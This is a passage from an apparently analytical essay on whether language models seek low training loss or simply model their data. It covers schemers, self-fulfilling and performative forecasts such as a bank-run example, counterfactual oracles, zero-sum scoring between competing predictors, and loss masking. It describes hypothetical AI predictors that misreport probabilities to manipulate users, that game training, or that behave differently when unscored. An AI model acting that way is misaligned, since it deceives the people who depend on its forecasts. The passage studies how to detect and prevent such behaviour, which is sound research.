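A loss-seeker could also store the conclusion permanently in its weights, as a habit of reporting its estimates. This would avoid most of the extra computation, but it may also remove the loss-seeking. Carlsmith notes that once a schemer has stored the conclusion "do well in training", gradient descent might keep that conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. If the same happened to a loss-seeker, the resulting network would report its estimates regardless of how it expected them to score, so it would be a data-modeler even though it began as a loss-seeker.

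To remain a loss-seeker, the network would have to be able to drop the habit when another answer would score better. That requires a check for unusual situations, but the check could take little extra computation if it used features the network already computes to predict text. So the argument about computation is strong against a predictor that calculates expected losses at every token. It is weak against one that does so only when the check triggers it, because on ordinary text that predictor would run almost the same computation as a data-modeler.

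### Whether such arguments predict what training finds

These arguments assume that we can judge how likely training is to produce an algorithm from a verbal description of it. Turner challenged that assumption in a 2023 exchange with Hubinger. He objected to reasoning in which someone describes an algorithm, such as a mass of interwoven heuristics for predicting text, and then thinks of another that should get lower loss, such as working out the whole situation at every token and choosing the output that minimizes loss. They conclude that gradient descent will favor the second algorithm, which is more or less a loss-seeker.

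Turner argued that loss doesn't constrain training that tightly, and gave two examples from ordinary practice. Developers often stop training early to make good use of their computing budget. They also use distillation, in which a network learns to match the output probabilities of a larger one. The smaller network can reach substantially lower loss this way than by training on the data from scratch until it stops improving, so ordinary training must have missed better settings of the same weights. Turner also considered even some of the best current theoretical results far too imprecise to settle the question. They guarantee an error rate of at most 2.7% on a standard set of handwritten digits, for networks whose actual rate is 2%.

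Hubinger answered that he wasn't assuming a model must *try* to do well in training, and that many algorithms do well without representing training. In his view, gradient descent selects for some combination of low loss and inductive bias, in unknown proportions, so researchers can hold one fixed and study the other. For instance, they can take a level of performance as given and ask which algorithm reaches it most easily. Turner at first found this somewhat more reasonable, but doubted that most people who reason about loss are that careful. After further thought, Turner denied that anyone knows that gradient descent selects for such a combination in the sense Hubinger's arguments require.

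Turner's original objection works well against the argument that loss-seekers are likely because trying to get low loss should work better. It is weaker against the extra-step argument, which compares predictors with equal loss. Hubinger's method is well suited to that comparison, but its result depends on judging which algorithm is easier to learn, and counting the steps in an English description is a crude way to judge that.

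Experiments on small networks give some idea of how crude code size is as a measure of complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) models transformers as trading loss against complexity to predict whether they will rely on tasks memorized from training or on a general method. It measures each strategy's complexity by the compressed size of its code. In three of the linear regression settings, the two strategies had nearly the same loss when training included few distinct tasks, and their code was about the same size. The theory therefore gave no strong reason to expect either strategy, but the networks' behavior was very close to memorizing. To fit this result, the researchers multiplied the general method's code size by five in those three settings.

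This is close to the situation of the loss-seeker and the data-modeler. The networks clearly preferred some strategies over others with nearly equal loss, and program length did not predict which. Other measures may do better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses one from singular learning theory, which studies models where many settings of the weights give the same outputs. It also finds evidence of a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but acknowledges that no results establish which measure to use for deep learning in general.

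Even with the right measure, the loss would have to be equal to a very fine tolerance. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) predicts when networks switch from simple features to complex ones by adding the bits needed to describe a model to the bits needed to encode the data with it. For a predictor that takes $K$ bits to describe and has an average loss of $\ell$ bits on each of $N$ tokens, the total is

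$$K + N\ell$$

If two predictors have exactly the same loss, the simpler one's advantage is the same number of bits however much text there is. But even a tiny difference in loss can matter more. If a loss-seeker takes 1,000 bits more to describe, a loss lower by one ten-billionth of a bit per token would make up for that over 10 trillion tokens. A larger difference in the data-modeler's favor would matter more than the 1,000 bits.

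Real training is unlikely to be that sensitive. Carlsmith defines "slack" as how far a model can fall short of the best achievable performance and still be what training produces. If there is little slack, a slight waste of computation could be enough to rule out loss-seekers, but they might survive if there is a lot. Carlsmith tentatively thinks that pretraining has less slack than fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, and that developers could reduce it by training for longer on more data. But he also warns that differences of around 0.1% could easily matter less than incidental choices such as when to stop training, in which case the conclusion "depends on the prior you came in with".

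### A predictor with no further goal

*Using predictors in corrigible systems* argues that training would push against a network distorting a prediction to bring about something later, because the distortion would make that prediction less accurate. An ideal predictor would have no such distortions, and so no goal beyond the next token. The essay allows that such a predictor might still be maximizing the quality of its present prediction, but argues that maximizing this harder would never give it a reason to care about anything else.

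That description fits a myopic loss-seeker as well as it fits a data-modeler. The argument therefore counts against deceptive agents and agents that sacrifice accuracy now for accuracy later, but it does not help decide between a myopic loss-seeker and a data-modeler.

It also makes the strong assumption that the predictor has no systematic errors on any input, including inputs unlike its training text. The essay says this requires training data that cover effectively everything and a network that has learned the loss function faithfully from them, and it acknowledges that real training may achieve neither. It also raises the possibility that chance differences between training runs could make one predictor goal-seeking and another not, but offers the guess that these differences would mostly produce errors that serve no goal.

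Finally, the essay sets aside cases where several predictions would each be accurate if made. In these cases, a predictor could favor one of them to serve some further goal without losing accuracy.

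## When a prediction changes what is being predicted

Loss-seekers and data-modelers give the same outputs on fixed text because nothing they report can change what comes next. But a forecast that people read and act on can change the outcome. Hudson and Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted system that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, traces to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

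Let $p$ be the report and $f(p)$ the probabilities that hold once the predictor has made it. The expected loss splits into the same two parts as before:

$$L(p; f(p)) = H(f(p)) + \mathrm{KL}(f(p)\,\|\,p)$$

The second part is still the penalty for misreporting, but the first part, the unpredictability of the outcome, now depends on the report. A loss-seeker that knows $f$ will give up some accuracy for a more predictable outcome whenever this lowers its total loss, which a data-modeler never does.

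### Choosing between accurate answers

A report is self-fulfilling, or a fixed point, if $f(p) = p$, and some questions have more than one such report. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, reporting an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of B leads to exactly those probabilities, and so does reporting 30% and 70%. Both reports are honest, so the second part of the loss is zero for each. The remaining loss is 0.500 nats for the 80/20 report and 0.611 for the 30/70 report, so a loss-seeker choosing between them reports 80/20. A predictor that simply reports its estimates doesn't favor either one, so something else must determine its report, such as which answer it reaches first.

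A single choice of 80/20 would be weak evidence of loss-seeking, because a data-modeler could make the same choice by chance. Choosing the more lopsided answer on many such questions would be stronger evidence, unless the predictor's tiebreaker favored confident answers for some unrelated reason.

Other scoring rules create similar preferences. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post that Oesterheld and colleagues later developed into their paper, considers questions with two outcomes. It proves that for any fixed point, under any strictly proper rule, either all higher fixed points score better or all lower ones do. Under a rule that treats both outcomes alike, as cross-entropy loss does, the fixed point furthest from 50% scores best. Other strictly proper rules reward making one particular outcome more likely, even if that makes the world less predictable.

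### The bank run

The two-answer example leaves out reports that are not self-fulfilling, and a loss-seeker may do better with one of those. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so if the newspaper prints the probability $p$, the probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

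The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, where the last term is zero. Suppose also that the probability of a run would be 0.3 if the newspaper printed nothing. The table gives the expected cross-entropy loss of several reports.

| Report | Probability of a run once printed | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (fixed point) | 0.100 | 0.325 |
| 0.3 (true if nothing were printed) | 0.246 | 0.565 |
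| 0.6 (fixed point) | 0.600 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 (fixed point) | 0.900 | 0.325 |
| 0.973 (lowest loss) | 0.937 | 0.252 |

A loss-seeker that has learned $f$ prints 0.973, although it can calculate that the probability of a run will then be only 0.937. The false report adds 0.018 nats to its loss. But raising the probability of a run from 0.9 to 0.937 makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.091 nats, so the total is 0.073 nats lower than for the honest report of 0.9. The loss has a shallower local minimum at the other end, where a report of 0.055 has a loss of 0.301.

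The slope of the loss explains why the fixed points are not optimal. For two outcomes it is

$$\frac{d}{dp}L(p; f(p)) = \frac{p - f(p)}{p(1-p)} - f'(p)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second is zero only if the report is 50% or a small change in the report would not affect the outcome. At 0.9 neither is true. The slope of $f$ is 0.64, and each extra percentage point in the report lowers the loss by about 0.014 nats.

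The post on proper scoring rules compares this to a betting market. Suppose a trader has bought many securities that each pay $1 if a candidate wins. If buying more at a high price would make a win more likely, the trader may buy at a small loss, because the purchase raises the value of all the securities the trader already holds. The market price then no longer shows what the trader believes.

### Who would print 0.973?

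Hudson and Treutlein call a predictor consequence-aware if it accounts for the effects of its prediction when choosing what to predict, and consequence-blind if it does not. Of the predictors considered here, only a consequence-aware loss-seeker prints 0.973. A consequence-blind loss-seeker chooses the best report while treating the probability of a run as given. If it also updates its beliefs on the report it is about to print, it can settle only at a fixed point, because after updating on any other report, a different one would be best. The bank-run test therefore cannot distinguish a consequence-blind loss-seeker from a data-modeler.

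A data-modeler might estimate what happens in a world where people read its forecast, in which case it also looks for a fixed point. Or it might estimate what would happen if nobody read the forecast, and print 0.3. That answer is wrong, because printing 0.3 lowers the probability of a run to 0.246. An inaccurate forecast therefore identifies a loss-seeker only if the error lowers the loss.

Training on historical text gives a predictor no reason to become consequence-aware, but it might become so anyway. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*, argued that a predictor's model of the world might include the predictor without identifying it as itself. Hubinger replied that such a predictor would store the same information twice, in the machinery that makes predictions and in its description of that machinery. He argued that training favors simple models, so it would merge the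 two, and the predictor would then identify with its own description. Maxwell objected that the training data usually contain nothing about the model. Hubinger's argument applies only once the data have led the predictor to model itself, which is more plausible for language models trained on text about language models than for most predictors. Even a predictor that recognizes itself need not choose its outputs by their effects.

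### How large the error can be

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the bank run example is typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point short of certainty, there is a world where that is the only fixed point but another report scores better. This holds even if we only consider worlds where the outcome always moves less than the report does. They also show that if $f$ is drawn at random from a smooth and sufficiently varied family of functions, then with probability 1 no report short of certainty is both optimal and self-fulfilling. A report could be both only by coincidence, such as when a fixed point lies exactly where $f$ is flat.

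Setting the slope of the loss to zero gives the size of the error at the best report:

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\; p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The factor after $f'(p)$ never exceeds about 0.22, so if each one-point change in the report moves the outcome's probability by at most a quarter of a point, the error is at most about 5 or 6 percentage points. The corresponding factor for the Brier score is 0.5, so errors can be about twice as large. A predictor with hardly any influence can gain almost nothing by misreporting, so an experiment that gave it so little influence would probably detect no difference between the two kinds of predictor.

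With two outcomes, a suitable scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small, but such rules are impractical. The post on proper scoring rules constructs one whose penalties grow exponentially with the reported probability. Suppose the outcome's probability moves by half a percentage point for each point the prediction moves, and the error must stay below one point. The rule must then penalize a small misreport near 2/3 about 4,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near 1/2. A model trained on such a rule might never learn to predict accurately near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a similar guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

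With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule, however impractical, can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. When the predictor's influence is small, the guaranteed bound on the error shrinks no faster than in proportion to that influence. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so changing its loss function could not remove the incentive altogether.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five outcomes, using the Brier score and randomly generated linear functions for $f$. Of 1,000 runs, 948 finished within the two-minute time limit. The best report was on average a Euclidean distance of 0.100 (median 0.076) from the true probabilities and 0.152 (median 0.092) from the fixed point. The error correlated more strongly with how lopsided the fixed point was (0.41) than with how strongly the report influenced the outcome (0.31). These functions do not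 model any real audience, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much a real loss-seeker would misreport.

The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares a "drift" model, in which the outcome moves toward the forecast, with a "reversion" model, in which a confident forecast makes the outcome less certain. For example, a candidate's supporters might stay home if they hear that the candidate is sure to win. Suppose the original probability of a win is 0.7. If the outcome drifts a quarter of the way toward the forecast, a loss-seeker scored by cross-entropy reports about 0.77, and the true probability becomes 0.72. Under Chan's reversion model, it reports about 0.65, and the true probability becomes 0.68. It understates the probability because a more confident forecast would make the election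 harder to predict. Tests for loss-seeking therefore need to predict the direction of the error, which requires knowing how the outcome responds to the forecast. Looking only for overconfidence isn't enough, because overconfidence has many other causes.

Sometimes no honest report exists. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without this care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while any forecast of 70% or less leaves the risk at 90%. The predictor gets the lowest expected loss, 0.44 nats, by reporting exactly 70%, the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care. Every forecast above 70% has an expected loss of at least 1.03 nats. If gradient descent kept adjusting a predictor to match the outcomes, its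 forecast would swing back and forth across the threshold without settling.

### A model that writes its own text

When people use a language model to write, a program draws a token from the model's reported probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. If the drawn token also counted as the correct answer, $f(p)$ would equal $p$ for every report, so any report would be accurate and its expected loss would be its entropy. A loss-seeker expecting this scoring would put a probability of 1 on a single token, which has a loss of zero. A data-modeler might still spread its probabilities over the ways a human author could continue. The loss-seeker would have to expect a score where there usually isn't one, a problem the next section discusses.

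A non-myopic loss-seeker would also aim to reduce its loss on later tokens. It might start a list or a refrain because the text that follows is easy to predict, even if a different continuation were more likely. A non-myopic question-answering system might similarly give answers that lead users to ask easier questions.

The behavior of such a predictor depends on how it combines its scores. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish minimizing total inaccuracy from maximizing total accuracy, where both totals cover every prediction the system will ever make. Suppose one answer would lead a user to ask 100 more easy questions, each with an expected loss of 0.1 nats, while another would lead the user to stop. A predictor that minimizes total loss would choose the answer that makes the user stop, since each new question can only add to the total. One that scores each answer as 1 minus its loss would choose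 the answer that leads to more questions, since they would add an expected 90 points. A predictor that minimizes its average loss would favor easy questions, but not a larger number of them for its own sake. A language model of the first kind might end a passage early, while one of the second kind might produce long, repetitive text.

Training on fixed text does not favor any of these. The number of tokens is the same whatever the model predicts, so adding 1 to every score changes neither the gradient nor which predictions are best. Developers could know exactly which loss they used in training and still not know whether a non-myopic loss-seeker would act to get more questions or fewer.

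Hudson and Treutlein describe two further policies that fit the same training record. A predictor with the first policy tries to look accurate in hindsight, so after making a forecast it would use any chance to make that forecast come true. A predictor with the second is myopic, but treats its choices as evidence about what copies of itself will do. It might accept a worse score on one question because its copies would then probably make similar sacrifices that improve its own score. An experiment could find no sign of ordinary non-myopic planning and still miss both policies.

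### Self-fulfilling predictions without loss-seeking

Making self-fulfilling predictions is not in itself a sign of loss-seeking, because retraining can produce them too. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, analyze a predictor that developers repeatedly update to match what happened after its last forecast. It does not choose reports by their effects. Each round is simply

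$$p_{t+1} = f(p_t)$$

If the newspaper in the bank-run example starts by printing 0.5, its next forecasts are 0.476, 0.446 and 0.410, and they continue down to 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, its next forecasts are 0.718, 0.738 and 0.759, and they rise to 0.9. The middle fixed point, 0.6, is unstable, so forecasts on either side of it move away. The starting point alone determines whether the newspaper reaches 0.1 or 0.9, and no step in the process compares the two.

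Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a prediction machine. Commenting on Maxwell's post about the same machine, Demski describes a person who often asks it what they will do next and tends to follow its answers. At first the machine predicts this person as it would anyone else. The predictions make the person's behavior a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make the behavior more regular still. The person and the machine end up at a highly predictable fixed point, even though the learning algorithm never searched for one. If the machine can predict this process, it may predict the end result immediately.

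Predictions can sometimes reach a fixed point without retraining. In Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, users might ask a predictor the same question repeatedly while it receives news of its last answer and the reactions to it. Its answers could then move step by step to a fixed point. Two predictors with no knowledge of themselves could do the same if each learned what the other had predicted. In another of Maxwell's scenarios, a predictor believes that a certain forecasting machine is always right, and it revises its account of the future until the parts are consistent. It will tend to revise the machine's forecast and the events that follow until they match. Maxwell later conceded in the comments that this wouldn't necessarily happen.

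In the bank-run example, these processes end at 0.1 or 0.9, while a consequence-aware loss-seeker reports 0.973. A forecast that comes true is therefore weak evidence of loss-seeking. If anything, a forecast that exactly matches the probability it brings about is evidence against a consequence-aware loss-seeker that knows $f$, because such a predictor could nearly always get a lower expected loss by misreporting.

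Some kinds of training could lead even a predictor without a scoring step to print 0.973. Treutlein and Hudson note that developers might try many versions of a learning algorithm and keep those with the best total score when deployed. This would select for reports that make the outcome predictable, since such reports score better. Selection would depend on the reports' consequences, so the predictor would not need to take them into account. Later experiments on learners that shift their own data test a similar effect.

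The training history therefore matters as much as the forecast. In the discussion under Maxwell's first post, Lukas Finnveden argued that gradient descent would eventually favor models that find fixed points if their predictions affected the data used to score them. But Finnveden agreed that a model trained only on data it couldn't affect, and then frozen, probably wouldn't behave this way. Such a model is the best test subject, because if it printed something like 0.973 on its first encounter with the bank-run problem, neither retraining nor selection on past results could explain it. The model would also need to know roughly how readers respond, and the experimenters would have to rule out imitation of a manipulative forecaster from its training text.

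### Hiding the prediction

One proposed remedy is a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen in a world its answer doesn't influence. In Stuart Armstrong's original proposal, a random process hides a small share of the answers until the outcome is known, and developers train the system only on those cases. The system's answer can't affect the outcome in these cases, so $f$ is constant and honest reporting again gives the lowest loss. This removes the incentive to manipulate the outcome, but also the difference in behavior that could reveal a loss-seeker.

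Hudson and Treutlein raise several problems. This kind of training is slow and expensive because most answers provide no training signal. Users whose answer is hidden may ask again in different words, and if they see the second answer, it can influence the outcome that the hidden answer predicted. Hiding answers also doesn't stop a non-myopic predictor from distorting the visible ones to affect which questions people ask later.

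Using several counterfactual oracles can bring back the self-fulfilling predictions that each is designed to prevent. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own answer but people will see the other's. If each keeps adjusting to the other, they can settle only at a fixed point, where neither answer changes in response to the other. The predictions are then self-fulfilling, even though each oracle leaves out the effect of its own answer.

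An oracle could instead predict a world in which it does not exist, but people in that world might simply build another one. It could assume that no such systems exist at all, but it would then be describing a world very unlike ours. Nobody knows how to train for that either, since developers cannot observe outcomes in a world without oracles. A less drastic option is to have the system predict what would happen if a much simpler forecaster answered in its place. If the simpler forecaster always output 0.5, the bank-run oracle would output 0.476. This answer is unique and requires no search for a fixed point, but it will be somewhat wrong once people read it.

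Chan suggests auditing forecasters and fining those who misreport. The fine reduces manipulation, but under strictly proper scoring rules and Chan's two models of influence, no finite fine eliminates it. Combining the fine with a fixed fee, paid regardless of accuracy, does eliminate it, because the forecaster can then affect only the fine. This may suit human experts, but Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also has to detect departures from the true probability, which is what the user wanted to learn from the forecaster.

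### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the user might take. If a forecast affects the world only through the user's decision, it can't change the outcome once that decision is fixed. The hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it.

But the predictor can still influence which action the user takes. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, the user wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 0.5 under the first action and 0.25 under the second. If the predictor is honest, the user takes the first action and the predictor's expected loss is 0.693 nats. If it falsely claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance of success, the user takes the second, and its expected loss falls to 0.562 nats. Nobody tests the false claim, because the user never takes the first action. In the hospital,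 a loss-seeker would claim that patients who received extra care had a risk above 90%, so that doctors would withhold it. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule for a single predictor prevents this if the rule treats outcomes alike and the user always takes the action that looks best.

Hudson overcomes this result by using several predictors and scoring each against the others. With $n$ predictors, predictor $i$ receives

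$$S_i = s(p_i) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j)$$

where $s$ is an ordinary strictly proper score for the action taken. Steering the user toward a more predictable action no longer helps, because the other predictors' scores would improve as well and cancel the gain. Being more accurate than the others still does.

Suppose the example has two predictors, and the user takes the action with the most favorable forecast from either. If one lies about the first action and the other is honest, the user still takes the first action, and the liar scores −0.223. If both are honest, both score zero. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the user takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities, and the predictors are honest about that action. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring of this form can guarantee this whatever the user prefers, at least among rules that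 treat all actions alike, all outcomes alike and all predictors alike.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. In the baseline training procedure, Hudson deliberately included the effect of the model's forecasts on the user's choice when calculating gradients. Models trained this way got better at predicting the outcomes of the actions the user took. Their forecasts across all actions improved at first, then became much less accurate, and the benefit to the user stopped growing at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's benefit kept rising. Zero-sum scoring also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. The version in which two slightly different predictions competed did this faster than training in which forecasts could not affect the user's choice. Because Hudson built the incentive to manipulate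 into training, the experiment tests the remedy but provides no evidence that ordinary pretraining creates loss-seekers.

The guarantee has several limits. It assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, although the version with differing predictions suggests that small disagreements may do little harm. Under the simplest decision rule, predictors have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions the user doesn't take. The list of actions also has to cover every way a forecast could influence the user. For example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose might still order a different dish because of the forecast. Someone has to write this detailed list, although Hudson shows that a user can search even a very long one efficiently.

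The proof also assumes that each predictor treats the others' reports as fixed. If a predictor expected its rival to be an exact copy whose report would always match its own, it would expect a score of zero whatever it said. It would then have no incentive either to manipulate the user or to be honest.

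## When no loss is computed or the loss can be altered

A bank-run forecast can expose a loss-seeker only because people read it and react. Ordinary use of a language model differs from training in a simpler way. The model still predicts the next token, but no program computes a loss. Whether this leaves a loss-seeker with nothing to seek, and so changes its behavior, depends on what it counts as its loss.

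### Loss as if in training, and loss actually computed

The loss-minimizing agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe keeps predicting what the training set would contain "conditional on being in training", even after training ends. It treats a user's prompt as the start of a training document and, by the proof for fixed text, reports its own estimate of how the document continues. This as-if seeker therefore gives the same outputs as a data-modeler that tracks the training set, even if it is certain that nobody is scoring it, so deployment is not enough to tell them apart.

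Another kind of loss-seeker might care only about loss that some program really computes. Suppose this actual-loss seeker thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that a program will score its output, and let $q$ be its estimate of the next token in the cases where one does. The expected loss of a report $p$ is then

$$\pi\,L(p;q)$$

The value of $\pi$ has no effect on which report is best, as long as it is above zero. An actual-loss seeker that assigns even a one-in-a-million probability to being in training will report what it would expect to see there, just as an as-if seeker does. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Alex Mallen finds it plausible that reward-seekers, the counterparts of loss-seekers in reinforcement learning, would also act in deployment as though they were in training. Mallen thinks their behavior in deployment is ambiguous, but that developers may resolve this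 ambiguity by continuing to train models on deployment tasks.

A small $\pi$ weakens the incentive to be honest. The overconfident report in the earlier three-token example adds 0.171 nats of loss when a program scores it. If $\pi$ is 0.001, the expected increase is only 0.00017 nats, which almost any other preference the model has could outweigh. At $\pi = 0$ the actual-loss seeker is indifferent between all reports, so something else determines its output. That could be a habit of reporting its estimates, in which case the seeker still behaves like a data-modeler.

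If a model's predictions stay the same after experimenters convince it that nobody will compute a loss, this is only weak evidence against actual-loss seeking. If its predictions get worse, this is better evidence for actual-loss seeking, but the announcement itself may have caused the change. A data-modeler that reads "nobody will check this" might predict sloppier text, because people write more carelessly when nobody checks.

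### Prompts that could not have come from the training set

Suppose a model that finished training in 2026 receives a news article dated 2035. An as-if seeker assumes that the article is a training document, infers that it must be fiction, a forecast or a misprint, and continues it accordingly. A data-modeler that tracks certain websites up to 2026 continues it the same way. A general inductor might instead conclude that its text now comes from 2035 and continue the article as real news. An actual-loss seeker might take the date as a sign that training is over, and would then have little or no reason to prefer one continuation to another.

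Whether a model treats the article as fiction or as news is therefore evidence about its camera, but only weak evidence about whether it seeks low loss. The as-if seeker and the inductor treat the article differently, but so do two data-modelers with different cameras.

For some prompts, the as-if seeker's objective may be undefined, as in the earlier discussion of GPT-3. It needs the probability

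$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{prompt, training}) = \frac{P(\text{prompt, next token} \mid \text{training})}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \text{training})}$$

which is undefined if the prompt could never occur in training. Real prompts rarely cause this problem, because web text includes fiction, typing errors and corrupted files, so almost any string has some chance of appearing. Networks also make mistakes on unfamiliar input for many reasons unrelated to their objectives, so a strange continuation of a strange prompt is poor evidence for either account.

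### Tokens that developers leave out of the loss

Some predictions go unscored even during training. Developers may tell the training program to skip certain tokens when it computes the loss, a practice known as loss masking. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, write the loss as

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \sum_i (1-m_i)\,\ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss at position $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 for excluded tokens and 0 for the rest. They point out that a token normally has two roles in training: the network learns to predict it, and then learns to use it as context for later tokens. Masking removes only the first role. The network still outputs probabilities for the excluded token, but nothing pushes them toward the right answer.

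Some large training runs compute no loss on certain tokens. *Apertus* (2025) describes two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained on 15 trillion tokens. To stop the models from reciting training text, the developers left about 2% of tokens out of the loss, or roughly 300 billion predictions per model. They also left out every token that marks the end of a document. Other developers have used this kind of masking to stabilize training or to keep models from learning dangerous material. *Empirical Evaluation of Loss Masking to Selectively Prevent Memorization* (Kosireddy and Lucas, 2025) tests it as a way to protect personal information.

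The effect on a loss-seeker depends on how the developers choose which tokens to exclude. Let $s_i$ be the probability that the program scores the position if token $i$ comes next. The expected loss is then

$$-\sum_i q_i s_i \ln p_i$$

and the report that minimizes it is

$$p_i = \frac{q_i s_i}{\sum_j q_j s_j}$$

If the choice of which tokens to score doesn't depend on which token comes next, every $s_i$ is the same and cancels out, so the honest report is still best. The 2% of tokens left unscored in *Apertus* are close to this case. The developers chose them using a hash (a fixed scrambling function) of the preceding text. A network could in principle compute the hash, but it is more likely to treat each token as having a 98% chance of being scored.

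If the program always skips one particular token, the best report leaves that token out. Suppose a predictor has beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program never scores the third token. The best report is (0.778, 0.222, 0). The end-of-document token in *Apertus* is an example. Training would push a data-modeler toward this report too, since the average push on the logit of token $i$ is

$$q_i s_i - p_i\sum_j q_j s_j$$

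For a network that reports its beliefs, this comes to +0.07, +0.02 and −0.09, so the missing token is not evidence that the network models its score.

The two predictors have different reasons for their outputs only where the program will skip the position whatever comes next, which makes every $s_i$ zero. An actual-loss seeker that can foresee this has no preference among outputs, while a data-modeler still outputs its estimate. An as-if seeker also outputs its estimate if it aims to match the training set, including the excluded tokens. But the push on every logit is also zero, so training at that position corrects neither the loss-seeker nor the data-modeler if its outputs drift.

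*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a case in which a network might predict that some tokens will be excluded from the loss. The developers found that long repetitive passages, in which a sequence of up to 13 tokens occurs 32 or more times in a row, often came with sudden jumps in the gradient. They deleted documents containing such passages and had the training program mask any that remained. By the fortieth repetition, a network that had learned this rule could infer that its next prediction would not count toward the loss. An actual-loss seeker would have no reason to keep predicting the repetition, but a data-modeler would. If the finished model kept predicting it, however, that would be only weak evidence against actual-loss seeking, because the model had few such passages from which to learn the rule and the habit of continuing shorter repetitions might carry over.

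### Ignorance or indifference?

The ordinary effects of masking could easily be mistaken for loss-seeking. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, fine-tuned a small base model on facts about fictitious authors, but left the authors' names out of the loss. The masked model then used a name in only 4.1% of its answers, compared with 34.3% for a model trained on the same text without masking. It often wrote "she" or dropped the subject. It had still learned about the fictitious authors, since it gave fully correct answers to 20.8% of questions, compared with 3.5% before fine-tuning.

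The formula above predicts this result without a loss-seeker, although a loss-seeker might well avoid tokens that never improve its score. When a name could have come next but another word did, the program scored the position and lowered the name's probability. It masked the positions where the name did come next, so nothing raised that probability again. The figures fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the model used names in 57.5% of answers, mostly by copying them from the question, so masking did more than leave the names untrained.

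Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, used masking to keep private data out of a model. They invented 100 private values, such as usernames and account numbers, and spread them over 10,000 of the 15,000 code documents in a pretraining set. They then masked passages that a separate reference model found surprising. After training, they revealed about the first three quarters of each value and gave the model 128 attempts to complete it. With ordinary training, they recovered close matches for 97% of the values. Masking cut this to 18% at an intermediate setting and 2% at the strictest. When they masked the same number of tokens at random, the figure stayed above 90%, as expected if random exclusion leaves the honest report best.

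A model would fail this test if it knew the private values but had no incentive to report them. It would also fail if it had never learned them, which is the simpler explanation.

The case closest to real indifference comes from Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They pretrained models with up to 1.8 billion weights while excluding medical tokens from the loss, and in some runs they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder. The models answered medical questions badly. One called bone cysts a type of bacteria and then repeated the word "bacteria" over and over. Others wrote fluent answers that were entirely false. An indifferent loss-seeker might produce such text, but so might a data-modeler that had never been trained to predict medical tokens.

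Bringing back the loss could help distinguish an indifferent predictor from an ignorant one. An indifferent predictor that still had good estimates should start reporting them as soon as it learned that they counted again, whereas an ignorant one would need training. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text their models needed to catch up with an ordinary model. At the largest size, models with masked medical tokens needed about three times as much of it as a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to remove after pretraining. This suggests that the masked models were ignorant, although the researchers did not test whether telling them about the change would have been enough.

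To be indifferent to unscored tokens, a network would also have to distinguish them from scored ones. There is some evidence that networks can do this. A simple classifier using the internal states of Rathi and Radford's models could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as it could in an ordinary model, but it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned something like a distinction between "trained" and "untrained" tokens. This might only be a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar text, which a data-modeler could also make. It would also be imprecise, because the program that picked out medical tokens used the text on both sides of each token, while the model has access only to what comes before.

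Masking has another side effect that looks like indifference. Wang and colleagues explain that training shapes a network's internal state at an excluded token only by how well that state helps predict later tokens. Gradient descent could therefore devote the network's computation there entirely to later predictions, making the present one worse. Excluded tokens still have a strong influence as context. Yuan and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training set with plausible but wrong words, then masked only those words. Masking did not reduce the damage to the models' predictions. Marking the same words as unreliable in the input, while still computing the loss on them, undid about 40% of the damage.

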